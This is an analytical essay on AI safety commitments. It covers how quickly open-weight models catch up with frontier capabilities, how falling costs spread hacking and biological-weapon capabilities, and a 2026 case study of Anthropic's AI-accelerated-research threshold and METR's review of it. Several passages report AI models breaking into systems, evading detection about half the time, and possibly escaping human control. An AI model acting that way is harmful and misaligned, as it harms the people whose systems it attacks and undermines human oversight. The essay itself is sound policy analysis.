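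An open-weight model therefore needs a much larger allowance for later gains before release. Suppose enhancements double a model's effective compute every year. A developer that retests a closed model every six months has to allow for an increase of about 1.4 times between tests. If people will use an open-weight model for three years, its developer has to allow for an eightfold increase at the start. The developer could reduce the uncertainty by first offering the model only through its own servers and watching what outsiders can do with it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

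## Falling costs and the spread of capabilities to other actors

A leading developer's capability trigger covers only its own models. How much it protects the public depends on how soon other developers, some with weaker safeguards or none, reach the same capabilities. Falling costs make that easier every year.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how capabilities spread. It starts from compute efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets for each dollar it spends on training compute. A developer that invests i dollars gets

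performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve the first function, and better algorithms improve the second.

These improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). They also let a given budget buy a more capable model, so the biggest spenders' models improve too (the performance effect).

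Pilz and colleagues illustrate how capabilities spread with three actors: a large company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a given ability. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to do so first, then the smaller company and finally the individual. By then, the large company has far more capable models.

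The best reason to apply capability triggers to the leading developers is that, if only the largest spenders can produce a new danger, tests at a handful of companies should find it before anyone else can create it. Rising budgets strengthen this argument. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

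But leading developers don't always reach a capability first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A small laboratory might build a dangerous biological tool of that kind before any leading developer has tested for its capabilities.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model is no more useful. Followers catch up completely on that task once they reach the ceiling. And followers can avoid the cost of training if a leader publishes its model's weights or someone steals them.

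### The cost of running a model

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

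That is a 725-fold fall, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), and the decline slows to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. The early rate matters more for a trigger because it applies to abilities that leading models have just acquired. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, so part of the early fall may come from competition rather than better technology.

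Recent models with similar scores also differ widely in cost. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost. In September, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a drop that large would take about nine months.

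Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Adjusted for model quality, posted prices roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The result also depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that models might have seen in training changed it by 0.49 log points a year. Earlier estimates vary widely too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.2-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24.5-fold on another.

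Roodman and Bye track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. Roodman and Bye's faster rate is probably closer to what an attacker would face, because an attacker can choose the cheapest model. But attackers need models to complete tasks, and performance on exam questions is a poor guide to that.

Suppose a model needs $1 million of inference to find one working attack. The table shows what this would cost later if each rate stayed constant, and when the attacker in Karnofsky's example, who has $50,000, could afford it.

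| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time until it costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | $77,000 | $5,900 | 14 months |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, after two years) | $213,000 | $45,000 | 23 months |
| 2.1-fold (Zhu) | $482,000 | $232,000 | 49 months |

If a developer tested this model and decided the attack was too expensive to worry about, that conclusion would remain correct for one to four years.

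### Training a model and copying one

These figures are for running a model that already exists. Anyone who wants a dangerous model without safeguards must first train, steal or download one, and training costs seem to fall more slowly than running costs. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic reported matching it for a tenth of the price, which is a factor of about 3.2 a year.

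These rates give a rough idea of how far behind a follower should be. Suppose the cost of training to a given level falls a-fold a year. A follower starts with 1/r of the leader's budget, and its budget grows s-fold a year. It reaches the leader's present level after

12 × log(r) / log(a × s) months

When a = 3.5, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget needs 22 months if its budget doesn't grow, and 10 or 11 months if it grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has.

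The best open-weight models are closer than that, four to seven months behind on most recent estimates. If spending alone explained such a short lag, their developers would need between a fifth and two fifths of the leaders' budgets, even with fourfold growth. Many of these developers are Chinese, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. One site is weak evidence about a developer's training budget, but followers probably have cheaper ways to catch up.

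Distillation is one of them. A developer sends a strong model, the teacher, a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to give the same answers. If it can also see how likely the teacher thought each possible next word w was, it can train the student to minimise

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word and q(w) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Outsiders usually see only the words the teacher chose, but a student can learn a lot from those. It is much cheaper than training from scratch because the teacher has already done the expensive trial and error needed to find good answers.

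Distillation is a problem for if-then commitments because most of them let a developer release a dangerous model once it has safeguards. A classifier can block requests for help with hacking, but another model trained on the released model's ordinary programming answers can still gain skills that hacking requires. Releasing a well-protected model can therefore help other developers bring an unprotected model closer to its capabilities. Anthropic removed much of the opportunity to distill Mythos Preview by giving access only to selected partners. It is hard to know how much this delayed other developers, since they can also hire experienced staff and learn from published research.

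### How far behind open-weight models are

Once one developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody else has to pay to train it. The date of that first release therefore matters more than the date when many developers could afford to train such a model.

The lag used to be longer. According to SemiAnalysis, open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI first offered it to developers, and GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after its release.

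The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of two open-weight models with those of earlier closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure for the next version, GLM-5.3.

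| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in hacking has narrowed since 2025, but there is no clear sign that it is still narrowing. Evaluators also disagree about individual models. AISI placed DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, while FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that placed it eight months behind.

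All these estimates measure past progress. If the lag is four months, an open model can do what the best closed model could do four months ago, but open models won't necessarily match today's best closed model in another four months, especially after a large jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model was nine index points ahead. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautioned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

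Open models are also cheap to run. AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. The gap was much wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 28 cents. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, so users can run similar capabilities without a data centre within about a year.

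In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models are less of a threat than they look because closed models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. This is a good argument about competition for customers, but it works less well for misuse, because an attacker who wants a model without safeguards may choose an open one even if it costs more. Cheaper closed models do help defenders, who can afford to check more software with them.

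The access effect also appears among closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies with a model above 50 on its index in mid-July, up from two in early June. A commitment by the first two companies would have covered every company at that level in early June, but only a third of them by mid-July.

### What a leader's trigger can gain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes two policy goals. One is to track the most advanced models, which need enormous computing clusters. The other is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, away from everyone who might misuse it. The second goal gets harder every year as that ability gets cheaper. But widely available models lag behind the leading ones, and during this delay,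 which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do. She would use that time to build defences instead of trying to prevent the spread indefinitely.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper therefore recommends also reducing the harm that a capability causes once it has spread.

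The timing condition can be adapted to show how long defenders have. If followers are L months behind the leader, and the leader warns everyone as soon as it has decided that its trigger has fired, then

time for defences = T × log₂(m) + L − longest gap between tests − time to test and decide

In the faster worked example, a fourfold margin gave 7 months of warning, the developer tested every 6 months, and decisions took 1 month. If followers are 6 months behind, defenders have 7 + 6 − 6 − 1 = 6 months. Monthly tests would give them 11 months.

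This formula doesn't include the leader's halt. Halting keeps the leader's own model from causing harm, but other developers continue to improve theirs. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that a pause by several leading developers would probably work only while few others could build the dangerous model. If followers are six months behind and the leader halts for a year, then for the second half of that year others would be offering what it had withheld.

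If an open-weight model with hacking ability similar to GPT-6 Astra's follows six or seven months after Astra's September 2026 release, it will arrive in March or April 2027. Defenders would then have had seven or eight months to prepare after OpenAI's first warning in August, and four of those months had passed by early December.

This is enough time to be useful, but only if the developer tells others what it has found. A company could fix its own safeguards, keep the finding private and still satisfy many if-then commitments, while others lost the time they needed. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require leading developers to share such information and to assess the risks of the ability spreading. This requirement would add little to the burden of a capability trigger and make it much more useful.

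Toner doesn't promise the buffer will be long enough. She is pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, and notes that a new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. Her proposal also doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control.

### Which dangers leave time for defences

Defenders probably have their best chance against hacking, because they and attackers compete over the same software. A defender with a better model can find and fix a flaw before an attacker with a weaker model discovers it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a sign that this is happening, a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared.

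After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into a working attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Defenders who publish more fixes can therefore give attackers more to work with until users install the update.

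A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may depend on equipment it can't easily replace or take offline. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. As an example on the other side, the article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke into its systems.

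Six months is probably enough for large software companies to fix many of the flaws in their products. Hospitals and power stations can't replace old equipment that quickly, but their operators could use the time to disconnect some of it and monitor the rest more closely. Monitoring looks especially worthwhile because GPT-6 Astra, though good at breaking in, evaded detection only about half the time in Irregular's tests.

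Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because a defender's better model doesn't cancel the advice a weaker one gives an attacker. Once a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, it has reached something like a performance ceiling for that task. Leading developers' newer models then offer little further protection, and defenders have to rely on physical measures.

Toner lists several defences, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Suppliers could probably extend screening within months, since it mostly means checking orders and customers, but new vaccines and antiviral drugs can take years. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI wrote in its early 2025 system card for Deep Research that its models were close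 to giving novices meaningful help in creating them. If open-weight models trail by no more in biology than in hacking, that buffer has since run out.

New pathogens are harder still to defend against. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker model. A few months' notice would give governments time to restrict materials and equipment, but probably not to develop a treatment.

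The buffer is least useful against a model that nobody can control, because the leader can't safely use such a model for defence. Even if the leader recognises the danger and never deploys the model, falling costs will eventually let someone less careful build another.

### Rules for every developer

If followers are only months behind, the obvious alternative is to bind them too. Anthropic no longer promises to act alone, because its rivals might carry on without strong protections. It would like third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which ones must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their standards, so that developers have no reason to look for the weakest.

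Such rules would cover every company that reaches a dangerous capability level, including those that get there later. But Anthropic also wants to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. That is reasonable while they are far behind, but the access effect eventually brings them to the same level. A rule that applies to any model above a certain capability would handle this better than one based on a company's size or spending.

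Existing rules are a long way from this. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and apparently leaves out open ones. Some of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so American rules alone wouldn't be enough. In essays published by Brookings, American and Chinese authors have explored whether their governments could coordinate against misuse by groups that belong to neither state. Terrorists with a powerful model would threaten both countries, so this is an easier subject for cooperation than the race between them.

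The main objection to trying to stop AI capabilities from spreading is that it would be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and was workable only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Training the most advanced models similarly depends on large computing clusters. But as Toner notes, limits on chip exports can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, and that may eventually be enough for a given capability.

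Regulators have the most influence while only a few companies can train a model and none has published its weights. They can't recall published weights, but they can delay their release. If open-weight models are six months behind the leading models, a rule that held back dangerous weights for another six months would double the time to prepare defences. A six-month halt by the leading company alone would add no time, except where followers rely on distilling its newest models.

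## The 2026 test of the trigger for AI-accelerated research

Every warning time depends on how fast AI models improve, and developers now use AI models to improve the next ones. Anthropic therefore set a threshold for the pace of progress. OpenAI has one too, but it rated GPT-6 Astra below even the High level for AI self-improvement. Anthropic announced in a filing of November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold, so its record that year is the only real test of such a trigger so far.

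### Why the pace needs its own threshold

The timing condition assumes that progress continues at a steady pace after the trigger fires. If AI keeps speeding up research, the warning time shrinks while the developer is using it. Suppose a safety margin would last W months at today's pace, but the pace itself doubles every d months. The margin then lasts

d × log₂(1 + 0.69 × W / d) months

In the first worked example, a fourfold margin gave the developer 14 months of warning, and it needed 13 to prepare its safeguards. If the pace of progress doubles every 12 months, the same margin lasts only 10.3 months. The safeguards are then 2.7 months late instead of a month early, even though on the day the trigger fired, progress was no faster than expected.

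A doubling every 12 months is plausible. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, revised its estimates in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) fitted one version of their model to an AI speed-up of 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November. If the speed-up kept growing at that rate, it would double about once a year.

Faster research also shortens the warning time in every domain, whereas a model's hacking skills can jump while its biological skills stay the same. To keep pace, a developer would have to speed up its work on safeguards just as much.

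### What the July 2026 wording requires

Early in 2026, Anthropic's analysis focused on full automation. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR objected, among other things, that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before it could do all of the work. It also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would change earlier than staff survey results.

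The July 2026 policy covers the gap that METR pointed out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold for AI research among the changes since February. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the new thresholds as more specific than the simpler statements they replaced.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can now meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other depends on the pace of progress and has three conditions:

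- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate, so that one year brings as much as two years normally would.
- AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. Hiring more staff or buying more computing power would not be enough.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

For the baseline, Anthropic considers both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without that help. The second comparison is a sensible precaution, because if Anthropic compared itself only with a slow period, it could mistake a recovery for an acceleration.

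The word "expect" lets the trigger fire before the doubling appears in any data, and "plausibly" means Anthropic doesn't have to prove the cause. Both are useful when proof would take too long. They also leave the company a lot of discretion, because two honest people could look at the same figures and disagree about whether to expect a doubling.

### The August risk report

Anthropic published its risk report on August 14, covering February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. It also reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reads Anthropic as less confident in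 that rating than before, because the company's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was an acceleration of just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated from it that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

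At 1.97 times the baseline rate, a company makes two years of progress in about a year and six days. No existing measurement could distinguish that from a doubling. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it didn't say that the result was too close to call, which was the most important fact for anyone following the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

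METR published its criticism on November 5 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner takes this to be the doubling threshold, and adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

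The cause was also in doubt in August. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, though it believed AI had become a key reason the faster trends continued. That is a fair argument for waiting, since the threshold requires AI to play a substantial part, but it became weaker the longer the fast pace lasted.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. To do so in the United States, a company must first file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, which it can amend before the sale. Anthropic filed its statement on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10.

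In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it added that it had "in the past not identified" an acceleration until afterwards, as quoted by Zinner, who compared the three versions. Anthropic also warned in the amendment that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

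Anthropic explained that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. A benchmark measures a finished model, but the research behind that model took place months earlier. Averaging over time adds another delay. Suppose the pace of progress doubles overnight and a company averages its progress over the past 12 months. It will measure 1.25 times the old rate after 3 months, 1.5 times after 6 months, and a doubling only after a full year. Averaging over a shorter period reduces the delay, but then one unusually good model can distort the result.

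The admission should reduce confidence in any promise that relies on Anthropic noticing an acceleration in time. It also supports including expected acceleration in the threshold, because a company that knows its measurements arrive late can allow for the delay.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's main assessment appeared on November 5, three days after the first amendment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. These staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment for the work, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

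METR's main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about benchmark difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

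Mowshowitz observes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single large step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. METR could add unreleased models, which it dated by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Adding them made a lasting change of pace look more likely and, Mowshowitz writes, raised the estimate from roughly 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9.

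| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| Private version, one leading indicator, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| System card for Opus 5.5, about late September | At least 1.5 times |
| METR, November, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, November, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, November, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

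METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case its models have improved less than they seem to have, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would cast doubt on Anthropic's doubling. Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 could exaggerate the ratio too. This matters because the threshold also compares the current pace with the fastest earlier one.

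METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. METR stressed that this figure was very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on one. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

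Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. That is close to 2^0.8, the speedup from AI if it accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The threshold doesn't require AI to double the pace by itself, so a factor of 1.7 would satisfy its condition on what causes the speedup.

It is harder to judge whether the trend meets the condition that it should lead to further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The most likely bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments, since faster researchers still have to wait for results. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without such a bottleneck rules out the strongest versions of the objection that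 limited computing power would prevent acceleration. He still considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later.

### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers accelerate.

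That reason is partly convincing, because falling costs and short lags already spread capabilities quickly. If Anthropic published a method for doubling the pace of research, its competitors would use it. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy, and it alone decided what to remove. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

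METR's access had other limits. It didn't ask for or receive the unreleased models to run its own tests. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

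Even so, the assessment is much better evidence than Anthropic's public statements. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it criticised the August report. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted material, but they no longer have to rely only on Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

### The determination of November 10

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, though the company called the assessment uncertain. The model also did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. A day later, the second amendment stated that Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

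Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of Anthropic's research. The difference also shows a weakness in testing this threshold model by model. The pace of progress comes from a whole sequence of models and the staff and computers that produced them, so no test of Mythos 5.2 alone could have measured it.

Someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. The company had disclosed in a document written for investors that a safety trigger had been met. The second amendment dropped an earlier statement that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

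The amendment also left out much of what outsiders would need to evaluate the decision. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. An observed doubling would leave data that someone could examine later, but outsiders need a dated forecast to check an expected one. Anthropic had redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

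### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimated the difference. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her calculation starts from the two sources of growth in effective compute, which are training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Suppose they normally provide a share s of progress. To speed up overall progress by a factor A, they must improve faster by a factor of

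1 + (A − 1) / s

For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must be 3 times as fast as normal if algorithms provide half of normal progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they provide two thirds. Cotra gives the same range, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally, so that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of each. If the supply of computing power doesn't grow any faster than before, researchers have to do 4 to 9 times as much work (2² to 3²).

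New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which happens sooner at a faster pace. Cotra therefore estimates that the necessary speed-up after several months of acceleration is about 10 times, with researchers thinking, reading and programming ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams have to coordinate and often duplicate work.

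The result depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. If labour mattered less than computing power and had an exponent of 0.3, Cotra's range for algorithms would require a speed-up of 10 to 39 times. With an exponent of 0.7, it would require only 2.7 to 4.8 times. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and it is best to treat 10 as a rough indication.

### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

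In October, Anthropic employees voted in informal polls on how much the best internal model sped up their work. Their average answer was about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate. Brinsa reports that staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Cotra's calculation can also run in the other direction. If researchers work L times as fast, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

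1 + s × (√L − 1)

The table applies this to several estimates from 2026. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so the true effects would probably be smaller.

| Estimated speed-up of researchers | Effect on progress if s = 1/2 | Effect on progress if s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's post, spring models) | 1.12 times | 1.16 times |
| 2 times (Kwa's minimum, April to June) | 1.21 times | 1.28 times |
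| 4 times (Anthropic staff, on Mythos Preview) | 1.5 times | 1.67 times |
| 12 times (Anthropic staff, October) | 2.23 times | 2.64 times |

Many people doubted the fourfold figure. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, took the figure to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour. The post judged this very unlikely. Its low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times, or about 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

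People often misjudge their own productivity. An employee may notice the hour that AI saved on programming and forget the time spent checking the result. METR (2026) considers surveys useful alongside other evidence, but warns that respondents find complicated quantitative questions hard to answer accurately. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

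Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

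A controlled experiment would be better, but researchers are struggling to run one. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall that METR's study of early 2025 found AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20%. The next study gave an unreliable result because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who benefited most were probably the least willing to join, which would make AI look less useful than it was. The researchers also had trouble measuring the time spent on a task when someone ran several AI agents at once.

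The low estimates mostly concern the spring and the high ones October, so the difference between them may partly reflect a real change. A speed-up of about 2 times between April and June would have made progress about 1.2 to 1.3 times faster, which agrees with the 1.2 times for May in the AI Futures Project's model. The staff figure for October is also compatible with METR's doubling. But this is weak confirmation, because a model with flexible assumptions can make many pairs of numbers agree. METR's conclusion depends on its benchmark data and the redacted evidence.

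### Whether the trigger fired in time

If the danger is full automation of AI research, the trigger fired early. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers reported "signs of life". Lifland and colleagues now expect that during 2027 AI will become good enough that a company would rather rely on it than on its entire human research staff. If they are right, the November 10 determination gave about 2 to 14 months of warning, and 2 months isn't enough to build much.

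The trigger looks late relative to the doubling itself. Anthropic's threshold allowed it to act on an expected doubling, but when it acted, METR had just measured progress at 1.9 times the old rate. Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If the crossing happened by July 15, as METR thinks plausible, Anthropic took 118 days to declare it. At double the normal pace, its effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time, as much as the company's first policy allowed between tests.

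August 14 is probably the fairest date for judging the decision. By then, Anthropic's private estimate was just below two, and the company thought it might already be above two. It could reasonably have expected a doubling soon, unless it expected the acceleration to stop. It had reasons to hesitate, since it thought its estimate was too high and could not separate AI's contribution from other causes. But the policy used the words "expect" and "plausibly" so that the company would not have to settle such doubts first. On this view, the trigger fired about three months late.

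It may still have been a false alarm. METR's estimate of 1.4 times for all developers, or the lower end of its range for Anthropic, would put the true pace well short of a doubling. The acceleration also surprised experienced forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. Such a large surprise is a reason to recheck the measurement, though the forecasts may equally have been wrong.

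A false alarm would have done Anthropic little harm, because the policy required little of it straight away. A three-month delay in recognising a real acceleration would use up almost half of the 7-month warning time in the faster worked example. Because a delay would be so much worse than a false alarm, Anthropic should have acted on the August estimate.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic's immediate response was mostly further assessment. It told investors that it was still examining the data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and that more reports would follow. The most distinctive of its policy's plans for this point is a state that Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", in which it would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees as well as AI systems.

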